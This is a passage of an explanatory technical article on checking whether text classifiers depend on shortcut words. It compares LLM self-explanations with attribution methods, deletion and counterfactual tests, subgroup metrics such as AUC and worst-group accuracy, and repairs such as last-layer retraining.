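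Cohen's kappa measures agreement on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. On English sentences from film reviews, kappa was mostly between 0.4 and 0.6. On news articles about forced labour, it ranged from 0.21 to 0.48 across the models for signs of excessive overtime, but only from 0.12 to 0.17 for abuse of vulnerability, which has fewer telltale words. On claims about the climate, Gemma 3 reached 0.24 and the other models 0.12 to 0.18. People agreed with each other only moderately on that task (0.36), so Gemma 3 was not far behind them.

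*Evaluating Human Alignment and Model Faithfulness of LLM Rationale* (Fayyaz, Yin and colleagues, 2024) found a similar pattern with older models. GPT-4 Turbo (April 2024 version) had a token F1 of 0.53 on pairs of sentences, compared with 0.27 for random words. It scored 0.43 on fact-checking, compared with 0.34, and 0.61 on short biographies of medical workers, compared with 0.22. The prompt behind these GPT-4 Turbo scores told the model how many words people had marked. Without that number, it scored 0.29 on fact-checking.

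One example paired a sentence about five children playing soccer with a sentence about ten children playing. People marked "five" and "ten" as the reason for the contradiction. GPT-4 Turbo listed "children" and "ten", while Llama 3 listed "children" and "playing", neither of which explains the contradiction.

In this part of the study, Fayyaz and colleagues gave the models the correct label and asked them to explain it. The overlap therefore measures how well a model can find evidence for a given answer. A model could do this well and still base its own labels on other evidence.

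### Deleting the quoted words

A more direct test is to remove the quoted words and see whether the label changes:

1. Run the model on a text and record its label.
2. Ask it for a fixed number of deciding words.
3. Replace those words with a neutral marker.
4. Submit the altered text in a new session, so that the earlier label can't influence the new one.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 with the same number of random words and with the top words from an attribution method.
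6. Compare how often the label changes in each case.

Fayyaz and colleagues ran a test of this kind on three small open models. At first they learned little from two of the tasks, because the models gave most texts the same label. Masking every word in the sentence pairs changed none of Mistral 7B's labels. So the researchers fine-tuned the models on each task and repeated the test. The table shows the percentage of labels that changed.

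| Task and model | Quoted words | Best attribution method | Random words | Words people marked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence pairs, Mistral 7B (2023) | 16.3 | 50.0 | 27.0 | 50.0 |
| Sentence pairs, Llama 2 7B (2023) | 33.0 | 46.7 | 26.7 | 50.0 |
| Sentence pairs, Llama 3 8B (2024) | 22.3 | 46.0 | 28.3 | 51.0 |
| Biographies, Mistral 7B | 8.9 | 16.8 | 2.7 | 14.2 |
| Biographies, Llama 2 7B | 14.2 | 16.8 | 5.3 | 20.4 |
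| Biographies, Llama 3 8B | 16.1 | 18.8 | 0.9 | 22.3 |

The attribution methods did better in every row, and for two models the quoted words from the sentence pairs did worse than random ones. This may be partly because the models sometimes listed the wrong number of words or words that weren't in the text, which could leave fewer words to mask. The biography test is also small. Judging by the percentages, it used about 112 texts, so the gap between Llama 3's quoted words and the best attribution method is only three texts.

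Fine-tuning may also have widened the gap, because it trained the models to label texts but not to explain the labels. On the sentence pairs, the agreement of Llama 3's quoted words with human marks fell from 0.43 to 0.30 after fine-tuning, while an attribution method's agreement rose from 0.45 to 0.49. Before fine-tuning, Llama 3 already classified the biographies well, and its quoted words changed 36.9% of labels there, compared with 28.8% for the best attribution method.

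Brandl and Eberle reached the opposite conclusion with newer models and no fine-tuning. They masked more and more words and tracked the gap between the probabilities of the right and wrong labels. Masking the words quoted in the models' answers reduced this gap at least as quickly as masking the words people had marked, and faster than masking the words selected by layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP).

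But this comparison favours self-explanations. The models had listed words without ranking them, so Brandl and Eberle measured which words had the most effect and masked those first. For LRP, they used the method's own ranking. When they masked the words the models had listed in random order, the sharp early drop disappeared. The result shows that the models' lists contained some influential words, but not that the models could identify which words those were.

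The kinds of words also differed. The models quoted phrases about trafficking, labour and working conditions. LRP gave high scores to the special tokens that mark the start of a text, and to dates, place names and sources such as "Reuters" and "CNN". Brandl and Eberle see this as a weakness of LRP, and the deletion test gives that view some support. But a news agency's name was the shortcut in the fake-news collection, and a model asked for the evidence behind its label is unlikely to mention one. A developer should test such words separately before dismissing them.

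### Comparing self-explanations with other evidence

AlMarri and colleagues compared self-explanations with SHAP values on financial tables rather than text. Four models from 2024 predicted bankruptcies, loan repayments and expired licences. The researchers then named a feature and asked each model whether that feature's effect on the prediction would be positive, neutral or negative. They compared the answer with the correlation between the feature's values and its SHAP values.

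| Model | Agreement, answer only | Agreement, answer with a reason |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 50.0% | 57.2% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 45.6% | 47.2% |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 28.9% | 37.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 25.0% | 29.4% |

Guessing would give about 33%. The models' answers seem to reflect what the feature names suggest rather than how the models used the numbers. But the questions were general, and a model might do better when explaining a particular prediction. The models were also poor classifiers, and some did worse than chance on the licence task.

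Teofili and colleagues tested three newer models, ChatGPT-5 (2025), Claude 4.6 (2026) and Llama 3.1 (2024), on individual predictions. The models decided whether two records describe the same thing, such as two listings for a camera. Across ten datasets, the models' explanations of their own decisions were often unstable and only weakly faithful, and the features they named as important often didn't match the changes that would have reversed the decision. Attribution methods were significantly more reliable but too resource-intensive for routine use.

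Ellmer is a compromise that collects the top features from several self-explanations and uses them to decide which changes to test. It performed about as well as the full methods at as little as a tenth of the cost. However, a search for shortcuts guided by self-explanations could miss a feature that none of them mention.

In *Support-Contra Asymmetry in LLM Explanations*, Patil (2025) used simple linear classifiers as outside evidence. DeepSeek-R1, a model from January 2025, labelled film reviews, news articles and short descriptions of things such as albums and companies, and explained each label. For each text, Patil took the five words that most supported the linear classifier's label and the five that most opposed it. Coverage is the share of words in each set that appear in DeepSeek-R1's explanation, so mentioning two of the five gives a coverage of 0.40.

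| Texts | Supporting words, right labels | Supporting words, wrong labels | Opposing words, right labels | Opposing words, wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptions | 0.515 | 0.302 | 0.120 | 0.211 |
| News articles | 0.534 | 0.472 | 0.154 | 0.247 |
| Film reviews | 0.277 | 0.212 | 0.130 | 0.198 |

These figures are for logistic regression, and a linear support vector machine gave the same pattern. Patil concludes that the explanations follow the predictive words in the text, and so aren't just made up after the fact.

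However, "supporting" and "opposing" refer to the linear classifier's label, not DeepSeek-R1's. If DeepSeek-R1 wrongly labels a review positive and the linear classifier correctly labels it negative, words such as "hilarious" count as opposing words, and any explanation written to justify the positive label is likely to mention them. The pattern would therefore appear even if the explanations only justified the labels and did not show which words decided them.

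In a second experiment, Patil tested how removing words from the news articles affected DeepSeek-R1's labels. Its accuracy was 87.7% when he removed opposing words, 84.8% when he removed supporting words, and 85.4% when he removed random words. DeepSeek-R1 was therefore sensitive to some of the words that the linear classifier had identified, but the experiment doesn't test whether the model's explanations mentioned the words that mattered for each label.

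### Checking concepts inside the model

Free-form explanations often mention ideas instead of exact words, so there may be nothing obvious to delete from the text. Bhan, Vittaut and colleagues (2026), in *NeuroFaith*, remove the idea from the model's internal calculations instead:

1. A second language model lists the concepts in the explanation, choosing from a fixed set for the task.
2. For each concept, the researchers average the model's internal numbers (its hidden state) over texts that contain the concept and over texts that don't. The difference between the averages is a direction $\vec{c}$ that represents the concept.
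3. They run the model again while subtracting increasing amounts of that direction from its hidden state $h$:

$$h \leftarrow h - \lambda\,\vec{c}, \qquad 0 \le \lambda \le 1$$

4. They fit a straight line to the label's probability as $\lambda$ increases. If the slope isn't statistically significant, the concept counts as unimportant.
5. The faithfulness score is the share of the named concepts that turn out to be important.

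If an explanation names three concepts and two of them matter, it scores 0.67. (The published formula counts positive slopes, which would mean that removing the concept raised the probability, so its sign is presumably reversed.)

Bhan and colleagues applied this to news articles and to clauses from legal contracts, using models from 2024.

| Model | News: accuracy | News: faithfulness, right / wrong labels | Legal: accuracy | Legal: faithfulness, right / wrong labels |
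|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 86.5% | 54.6% / 65.1% | 40.3% | 58.9% / 40.5% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 88.7% | 96.0% / 92.3% | 59.7% | 56.0% / 58.3% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 88.9% | 74.0% / 72.4% | 58.1% | 53.0% / 31.6% |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 80.6% | 86.6% / 84.1% | 82.9% | 94.8% / 84.4% |

Neither size nor accuracy guaranteed faithfulness. On news, the 9B version of Gemma 2 was much more faithful than the 27B version. The three Gemma models had almost the same accuracy on news, but their faithfulness on correctly labelled articles ranged from 54.6% to 96.0%.

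The score doesn't penalise omissions. If a model used a footer and one sensible concept but its explanation included only the concept, the explanation would score 100%. The fixed set of concepts probably wouldn't include the footer anyway. NeuroFaith can therefore detect stated reasons that the model didn't use, but a high score doesn't rule out a shortcut.

### Evidence that self-explanations help

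*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) tests whether a model's explanations of its own behavior help other language models predict what it will do. For every model tested, the explanations made the predictions more accurate, by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points. For the best models, they corrected about a third of the wrong predictions. A predictor that is right 70% of the time without explanations, for example, would be right about 80% of the time with them. Very weak models gave less useful explanations, but beyond a modest level of ability, larger models' explanations weren't reliably more useful.

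This is good evidence that self-explanations contain information about a model's behaviour. It is consistent with the poor results from deletion tests, because an explanation can describe a model's general tendencies correctly and still name the wrong words for one text. But even with the best explanations, about two-thirds of the wrong predictions remained wrong. An average gain could also hide a shortcut that affects only a few texts.

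### Are the tests unsuitable?

In a 2026 position paper, Herrewijnen and colleagues argue that existing faithfulness tests don't suit self-explanations, for three main reasons. Language models can give different answers to the same prompt. Tiny changes, such as a missing comma, can affect their answers. And they may ignore the text and answer from what they learned in training, in which case deleting words doesn't change the answer.

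Controls can deal with much of the first two problems. Suppose a model changes its label for 4% of texts when it is run again, for 10% when random words are deleted and for 25% when the quoted words are deleted. Deleting the quoted words then changes the label more often than deleting random words, by about 15 percentage points. Reporting only the 25% would overstate the effect of the quoted words.

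The third problem can make comparisons useless. Masking the whole text left all of Mistral 7B's labels unchanged, so no choice of words could have passed that test. But the result still shows that the labels didn't depend on the text, which means an explanation that attributes them to particular words is wrong. Herrewijnen and colleagues accept that an unchanged label can be evidence of an unfaithful explanation.

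A model can keep its label after losing a word it used, because another word is also enough, as with "refund" and "urgent" in the spam filter. An unchanged label therefore doesn't always show that the model didn't use the deleted word. Herrewijnen and colleagues are right that tests go wrong when they assume each word contributes independently. Deleting groups of words together helps and doesn't require that assumption.

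Many of these objections apply equally to LIME and SHAP, which also run the model on altered texts, so they are reasons to improve the tests rather than to exempt self-explanations from them. Herrewijnen and colleagues propose judging self-explanations by whether they help people make good decisions, for example by treating them as arguments that a person can check. This makes sense for someone deciding whether one label is right, but it's much less helpful for finding shortcuts, because a good argument for a label can leave out the footer that led the classifier to choose it. Their proposal also still depends on some test of faithfulness, since they say that people can't safely act on an unfaithful explanation.

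### Training models to give more consistent explanations

Doi and colleagues trained two older models, the 7B and 13B versions of Tulu 2 (2023), to name the words that mattered. For each training text, they found the most influential word with a leave-one-out test, which blanks out one word at a time, and trained the model to give that word as its explanation.

Before training, when the 7B model labelled short messages by sentiment, removing the word it named changed the label 12.0% of the time. After training, this rose to 30.0%. For the 13B model, it rose from 14.0% to 25.5%. The trained models were close to the best possible result for this test, because most labels didn't depend on a single word. In the training texts, removing even the most influential word changed the label only 34% of the time for the 7B model and 30% for the 13B model.

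Training on explanations improved 15 of 18 results across three tasks and three kinds of request. Training on correct labels instead mostly didn't help. The models also improved when they could name several words. But the training and the test both relied on blanking out words, so some of the improvement may be specific to that way of measuring importance.

In *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say*, Admoni, Amir and colleagues (2025) used two Llama models from 2024 to answer multiple-choice questions and generate five explanations for each answer. They used LIME to score how much each word in the question contributed to the answer and to each explanation, then compared the answer's word ranking with each explanation's. A correlation of 1 means the rankings are the same, and 0 means they are unrelated. For Llama 3.1 8B on one set of common-sense questions, the average correlation was 0.05 for the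 worst of the five explanations and 0.32 for the best, so asking again can give quite a different result.

They then trained the model to prefer the best explanation over the worst. The average correlation rose from 0.18 to 0.21, with little change in accuracy. Training it only to imitate the best explanations lowered the correlation to 0.11.

The improvement mostly didn't carry over to other attribution methods. LIME and integrated gradients agreed about as often as random rankings would. They picked the same best explanation out of five about 20% of the time, and their top threes overlapped by about 60%. Admoni and colleagues describe this agreement as moderate. A developer who trains a model this way may therefore get explanations that agree better with LIME but are no more consistent with the label by another measure.

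## What should be tested when a highlighted word looks suspicious?

A suspicious highlighted word suggests, but doesn't prove, that the classifier relies on it. A developer can test this by scoring the classifier separately on texts that contain the word, then changing the word and running the classifier again. If the classifier depends on a word it shouldn't use, retraining can reduce the problem, but usually makes the classifier somewhat worse in other respects.

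### Should the classifier use the word at all?

A word can correlate with a label in the training data without affecting the correct label. *Informativeness and Invariance* (Eisenstein, 2022) gives the example of "the pizza was amazing" in reviews by people who like pizza. Both "pizza" and "amazing" correlate with positive reviews in this case, but replacing "pizza" with "movie" leaves the sentiment unchanged, while replacing "amazing" with "greasy" reverses it. A classifier that relies on "pizza" will fail on reviews by people with other tastes.

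A word can also affect the correct label without being correlated with it. Suppose a collection has equal numbers of reviews with "was great", "wasn't great", "was awful" and "wasn't awful". Half the reviews with "great" are positive and half are negative, so the word alone doesn't help predict the label. Yet swapping "great" for "awful" reverses the correct label every time. Correlation alone therefore can't show whether a word is a shortcut.

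Some words are good evidence only in context. Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, compare a director's name in a film review with the word "not". Swapping one director for another shouldn't change the correct label, so a developer can test whether the classifier's label stays the same after the swap. Removing "not" often changes the correct label, and when it does, the classifier's label should change too. But the classifier shouldn't choose the same label whenever "not" appears. To test for that, a developer needs texts that contain "not" but have different correct labels.

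Such texts are hard to collect without changing something else. Joshi and colleagues tested RoBERTa-large on pairs of sentences that share most of their words, but where the second doesn't follow from the first. The model got 93.6% right on one test set and 56.2% on another, which used constructions that were rare in the training data, such as the passive voice. The lower score may therefore partly reflect unfamiliar grammar.

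### Scores on texts with and without the word

Suppose the suspicious word is the name of a religious group, and the classifier is meant to flag toxic comments. The developer takes 10,000 harmless comments and counts how many the classifier flags.

| Harmless comments | Number | Flagged | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming the group | 500 | 100 | 20% |
| All others | 9,500 | 285 | 3% |
| Total | 10,000 | 385 | 3.85% |

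The overall rate of 3.85% hides the gap because only one comment in 20 names the group. Closing the gap would lower the overall rate by only 0.85 percentage points.

With 500 comments, the 95% confidence interval for the 20% runs from about 17% to 24%, so chance can't explain the difference. If the test set had only ten comments naming the group and the classifier flagged two, the interval would run from 3% to 56%, and the developer would have to collect more comments.

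These rates depend on the score at which the classifier starts to flag comments. Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019), in *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification*, avoid choosing a cutoff by using the AUC, the probability that a random toxic comment scores higher than a random harmless one. Here are made-up scores for eight comments:

| | Harmless | Toxic |
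|---|---|---|
| Naming the group | 0.60, 0.70 | 0.90, 0.95 |
| Others | 0.10, 0.20 | 0.65, 0.80 |

The classifier puts 15 of the 16 pairs of toxic and harmless comments in the right order, for an overall AUC of 0.94. Borkan and colleagues add three narrower comparisons:

- Among comments that name the group, the AUC is 1.
- Between toxic comments that name the group and other harmless ones, it is also 1.
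- Between harmless comments that name the group and other toxic ones, it is only 0.75.

The last figure shows that the classifier's fault is scoring harmless comments too high when they name the group. A cutoff high enough to leave all of them unflagged would miss the toxic comment that scored 0.65.

All these scores depend on reliable labels. If the labellers were too quick to call comments about the group toxic, the classifier's false alarms would count as correct. Borkan and colleagues also show that their measures miss some differences, for example when a group's scores have the same average as everyone else's but are more spread out.

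When there are many groups, a common summary is worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the group where the classifier does worst. *WILDS* (2020), a collection of datasets for testing classifiers under changed conditions, includes CivilComments, a set of 450,000 online comments. *WILDS* pairs each of eight identities, such as Christian or female, with each of the two labels, and reports the lowest accuracy among the resulting 16 groups.

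### Changing the word

A gap between subgroups may have a cause other than the highlighted word. Comments that name a religious group may also be angrier or longer, and the classifier may be reacting to those differences. A counterfactual edit separates these explanations by removing or swapping one feature while leaving the correct label unchanged.

In the example, the developer could replace the group's name with "neighbours" in the 100 flagged comments and run the classifier again. If 80 of them are no longer flagged, the classifier depended on the name. If only five change, something else in those comments is probably responsible. Some labels may change after any edit, so the developer can swap an unimportant word in the same comments as a control. The developer can also insert the name into harmless, unflagged comments and check whether the classifier then flags them.

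*Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021) calls tests of this kind invariance tests. Their counterpart, the sensitivity test, checks whether the classifier's label changes after the smallest edit that reverses the correct label. Sensitivity tests are useful too, because a classifier that gave every comment the same label would pass every invariance test.

### Necessity and sufficiency

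Balkır, Nejadgholi and colleagues (2022), in *Necessity and Sufficiency for Explaining Text Classifiers*, used these edits to give each word a necessity score and a sufficiency score. In their example, "I hate women", the word "women" should be necessary for a hate speech label, because "I hate oranges" isn't hate speech, but it shouldn't be sufficient, because a harmless sentence can mention women.

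They calculate the scores for a word in a sentence that the classifier has labelled hateful:

1. Blank out random sets of words many times. For necessity, each set includes the word in question, and for sufficiency, each set leaves it in place.
2. Fill the gaps with a language model that they trained further on harmless text only. Otherwise it might write something hateful around the name of a group, and a correct classifier would then flag the result.
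3. Run the classifier on the new sentences.
4. Necessity is the share of sentences that lose the hateful label when the word changes. Sufficiency is the share that keep the label when the word stays and other words change. (Both are weighted averages. For necessity, sentences with fewer changes count for more, and for sufficiency, those with fewer original words left do.)

Necessity is close to comprehensiveness. Sufficiency here differs from the earlier score of the same name. High sufficiency for an identity term is a bad sign.

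Balkır and colleagues trained six BERT classifiers on three datasets, using labels for hate speech or for abuse more broadly. They scored the words "women" and "Muslims" in hateful test sentences, then checked how often each classifier flagged neutral or positive sentences about the same group. The table names each dataset by its first author.

| Classifier | "Women": sufficiency | "Women": harmless sentences flagged | "Muslims": sufficiency | "Muslims": harmless sentences flagged |
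|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founta, hate | 0.29 | 2% | 0.81 | 78% |
| Founta, abuse | 0.34 | 2% | 0.82 | 78% |
| Davidson, hate | 0.21 | 2% | 0.74 | 78% |
| Davidson, abuse | 0.43 | 31% | 0.41 | 22% |
| Vidgen, hate | 0.71 | 36% | 0.88 | 82% |
| Vidgen, abuse | 0.64 | 42% | 0.88 | 96% |

Sufficiency correlates at about 0.95 with the share of harmless sentences flagged, across the 12 pairs of classifier and group. The sufficiency scores came from hateful sentences, which the classifiers had labelled correctly, so sufficiency can reveal a problem on harmless texts before anyone has collected any.

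Low necessity was a sign of the opposite fault. The Founta abuse classifier, which had the lowest necessity for both groups (0.54 and 0.65), flagged 37% of abusive sentences about objects such as cauliflower. The Vidgen hate classifier, which had the highest (0.96 and 0.97), flagged none of them.

The method needs about 100 altered sentences per word, and the language model's fillings were of mixed quality, especially when a sentence had many gaps. But anyone can read the altered sentences and judge whether the test was fair.

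### From a list of candidates to verified patterns

A developer can only run these tests on words that somebody suspects. UNMASK, Ravuru and Srivastava's method from August 2026, has a language model propose the candidates:

1. **Candidates.** GPT-4o reads unlabelled training texts in batches of 40 and proposes surface patterns, each written as a short rule that a program can check. For MNLI, a collection of sentence pairs, this gave 625 candidates, and removing faulty and duplicate rules left 172.
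2. **Statistical filter.** A program checks which patterns go along with a label in 70% of the sample, and whether the association holds in the other 30%. The ten best go forward.
3. **Screening.** The program applies the subgroup check described earlier and keeps the patterns that seem to draw the classifier to the wrong label.
4. **Edits.** GPT-4o rewrites texts to remove the pattern but keep the correct label. The rule confirms that the pattern is gone, and a second language model labels the new text without seeing the intended answer. A pattern counts as verified if removing it lowers the probability of the suggested label by more than 3 points on average, with a p-value below 0.01.
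5. **Retraining.** The same rules sort the training texts into groups for a repair.

In MNLI, the second sentence of each pair follows from the first (entailment), contradicts it, or does neither (neutral). The table shows five of the ten patterns. The odds ratio is the odds of the label when the pattern is present, divided by the odds when it is absent.

| Pattern | Suggested label | Odds ratio | Edited pairs | Average fall (points) | BERT | RoBERTa |
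|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over half the words shared | Entailment | 3.18 | 188 | 13.2 | verified | verified |
| Negation in the second sentence | Contradiction | 2.86 | 421 | 7.9 | verified | verified |
| Second sentence over 1.5 times as long | Neutral | 3.26 | 93 | 11.1 | verified | verified |
| Opposite absolutes, such as "all" and "nothing" | Contradiction | 8.05 | 47 | 10.1 | verified | not verified |
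| "Always", "all" or "every", then "never", "none" or "no" | Contradiction | 10.01 | 27 | 7.4 | not verified | not verified |

All ten patterns passed the screening for both models, but the edits confirmed only nine for BERT and six for RoBERTa. For three of RoBERTa's four unverified patterns, the average effect was below 3 points. A model can therefore have a subgroup gap without demonstrably relying on the pattern, which is why the edits are worth the extra effort.

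The pattern with the odds ratio of 10.01 is weaker evidence. Of the pairs with this pattern, 83% were contradictions, yet the test did not detect that either model depended on it. But the average fall of 7.4 points was almost as large as for negation, and the test had only 27 pairs. Ravuru and Srivastava calculate that it had about a one-in-three chance of detecting an effect of that size. They would have needed roughly 120 pairs for an 80% chance at their threshold. The result is better described as inconclusive, though they think BERT and RoBERTa ignore the pattern.

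The rules can also cover length and formatting, which highlighted words tend not to show. For example, both models depended on the relative length of the sentences.

### Dependence on a pattern doesn't make it a shortcut

On two collections of film reviews, the statistical filter selected mostly sentiment words, such as "excellent" and "stupid". Thirteen patterns appeared in enough texts to test. The edits confirmed none of them as shortcuts, and the average effects were below one point. Ravuru and Srivastava count this as a success, because sentiment words are legitimate evidence and the method shouldn't flag them.

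However, an edit that removes "excellent" has to keep the review positive, so other praise remains or takes its place. As with "refund" and "urgent", the classifier could stay just as confident even if it relies heavily on "excellent". None of the tested words was a shortcut, but the classifier may still use them.

On CivilComments, the edits verified all ten patterns for both models. Most were names of religious, racial or other groups, but the largest effect came from insults such as "idiot" and "stupid". Removing them, together with any other listed patterns in the same comment, lowered BERT's probability of "toxic" by 66.8 points in one training run. Few people would call insults a shortcut, because they are a large part of what makes a comment toxic. Once the edits show that a classifier depends on a pattern, a person still has to decide whether that dependence is acceptable.

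UNMASK also can't find patterns that its authors can't express as a rule, such as topic or writing style. On CivilComments, it recovered six of the eight identities but missed "male" and "female". Its edits also change more than the targeted pattern. For example, a rewrite that avoids "never" may also alter the rhythm or length of a sentence. Because the method removes overlapping patterns together, the measured fall is an upper limit for each pattern. A human reviewer checked 100 accepted edits and found that 94 had kept the correct label.

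### Retraining the last layer

If the classifier does depend on a shortcut, the simplest repair is to delete the shortcut words from the training texts and train again, as crowd workers did with the newsgroup classifier. That works for a footer, but it would be a poor choice for the names of groups in hate speech detection, where the correct label can depend on them.

In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) proposed an alternative that takes little compute. A neural network converts its input into a list of numbers, and its last layer is a linear classifier that weighs those numbers. The method retrains only this layer, on a small set of examples in which the shortcut doesn't predict the label.

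A network was trained to tell land birds from water birds using pictures, 95% of which had the matching background. It got 73.8% right on the combination of bird and background where it was least accurate. With the backgrounds replaced by plain grey, the same network got 93.7%, almost as much as one trained on balanced backgrounds. The network had learned to recognise the birds but gave the background too much weight.

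For the footer classifier, the 1,000 texts fall into four groups: 160 positive texts with the footer, 40 positive texts without it, 40 negative texts with it, and 760 negative texts without it. Taking 40 from each group gives 160 texts in which the footer does not help predict the class. The developer would do this with training or validation texts and keep the test set for checking the result. In the news collection where the subject field separates the classes perfectly, two of the four groups would be empty, so this balancing would be impossible without new data.

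The benefit seems to come from balancing the retraining data. In *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) found no improvement when the retraining data had the same imbalance as the original training data, and large improvements when it was better balanced. A developer therefore has to identify the shortcut, or find a stand-in for it, before retraining can help.

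UNMASK's rules form the groups, so nobody has to label identities by hand. The table compares these rules with simpler ways of finding patterns. All the comparisons use BERT on CivilComments and the same retraining method.

| Source of the patterns | Worst-group accuracy | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No repair | 58.97% | 92.59% |
| Single words most associated with a label | 64.80% | 90.44% |
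| The same, after the statistical filter | 68.19% | 90.51% |
| Language model's suggestions, unfiltered | 65.10% | 89.71% |
| UNMASK | 71.84% | 90.99% |

UNMASK raised worst-group accuracy by almost 13 points, to 71.84%, and lowered average accuracy by 1.6 points. Ravuru and Srivastava compare the 71.84% with the 70.1% that Kirichenko and colleagues reached using hand-labelled groups. The comparison is rough because Kirichenko and colleagues merged all the identities into one feature, while UNMASK's figure is the lowest of 16 groups.

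The original classifier did worst on toxic comments that mention Christians, missing about 41% of them. Its worst-group accuracy therefore reflected missed toxic comments, not false alarms like those in the worked example. Balancing the groups also balances toxic and harmless comments, which probably makes the classifier more likely to flag any comment. Some of the improvement may come from this greater tendency to flag comments rather than from less reliance on the names of groups.

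Retraining the last layer also doesn't remove the dependence completely. When Ravuru and Srivastava repeated the edits on retrained BERT models, the average effect of removing the verified patterns had fallen by 62%. In *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (2023), Le, Schlötterer and Seifert similarly found that, on medical data, the method can improve performance on the worst group but leaves models susceptible to shortcuts.

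### What other repairs cost

The best repair depends on the task. On MNLI, retraining BERT's last layer lowered worst-group accuracy from 62.07% to 37.93%. A variant of a method called product of experts raised BERT's accuracy from 52.41% to 64.99% on a test built to catch reliance on shared words, where guessing gives 50%. It trains a small model that uses only the suspicious patterns, then trains the main model alongside it, so the main model gains little from learning those patterns again.

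On CivilComments, product of experts with UNMASK's patterns raised fewer false alarms but missed more toxic comments than the average for the three simpler sources of patterns. It was more accurate on harmless comments about each of the eight identities, by up to 6.1 points, and less accurate on toxic comments about each, by up to 5.9. Ravuru and Srivastava say this happened because it weakened the link between identities and toxicity more strongly. Average accuracy over the 16 groups was nearly the same, so a developer has to look at both kinds of error and decide which matters more.

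Another approach erases a pattern from the network's internal numbers. Joshi and colleagues found that this did little harm to accuracy when the pattern was an irrelevant "!!" at the end of a sentence. Accuracy fell sharply when they erased information about words shared by the sentences being compared, because the network needs that information for the comparison. In Ravuru and Srivastava's film-review experiment, erasing the sentiment patterns lowered accuracy from 92.07% to 72.22%.

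### When the highlighted words look fine

A classifier may rely on a shortcut even when no highlighted word looks suspicious. Balkır and colleagues' Davidson hate classifier flagged 78% of harmless sentences about Muslims, yet LIME gave the word "Muslims" an average score of −0.002 in the hateful test sentences. SHAP gave it 0.89, so a user of SHAP would probably have noticed the shortcut.

Swapping certain words is therefore worthwhile even when nobody suspects them. *NOMATTERXAI* (Nguyen, Michels and colleagues, 2024) describes a program that replaces words that seem unimportant to the label with opposites of the same kind, such as "Democrats" for "Republicans". The program keeps the new text if the label stays the same and its probability changes by no more than 5 percentage points. When the program swapped only gender words, a smaller share of texts met these conditions for classifiers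 that a separate test had found to be more biased.

They also told crowd workers how often each of two classifiers' decisions stayed the same after such swaps. The workers picked the less biased classifier more often than chance. This task is easier than judging highlighted words, since the workers only had to understand the percentages.

Automatic word swaps need checking because they can reverse a text's meaning. In one published example, the program changed "perfectly legal" to "perfectly illegal". A short list of swaps written by hand is safer for testing a particular attribute.

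### An order of work

Together, the scores, the highlighted words and the tests suggest the following procedure:

1. Compute recall, precision and F1 on a held-out test set and, if possible, an outside test set. Note which kinds of error are most costly for the task.
2. Inspect highlighted words on a varied selection of texts, including some that the classifier got wrong, and list every word or pattern that looks suspicious.
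3. Add candidates that nobody has noticed in the highlights: names of groups, sources and authors, as well as length, formatting and missing text. Do this even if all the highlighted words look fine.
4. For each candidate, decide whether the correct label could depend on it always, never or only in context.
5. Compare error rates on texts with and without the candidate, separately for each correct label. Collect more texts if a group is too small to give a useful answer.
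6. Edit the candidate out of some texts and into others, with control edits for comparison. Edit features that can replace each other together. Have a person check a sample of the edits, and treat a null result from a few dozen pairs as inconclusive.
7. If the classifier depends on something it shouldn't, choose a repair that suits the task, then repeat steps 1, 5 and 6 on texts that played no part in the repair. Compare false alarms and missed cases separately before deciding whether to keep the new version.
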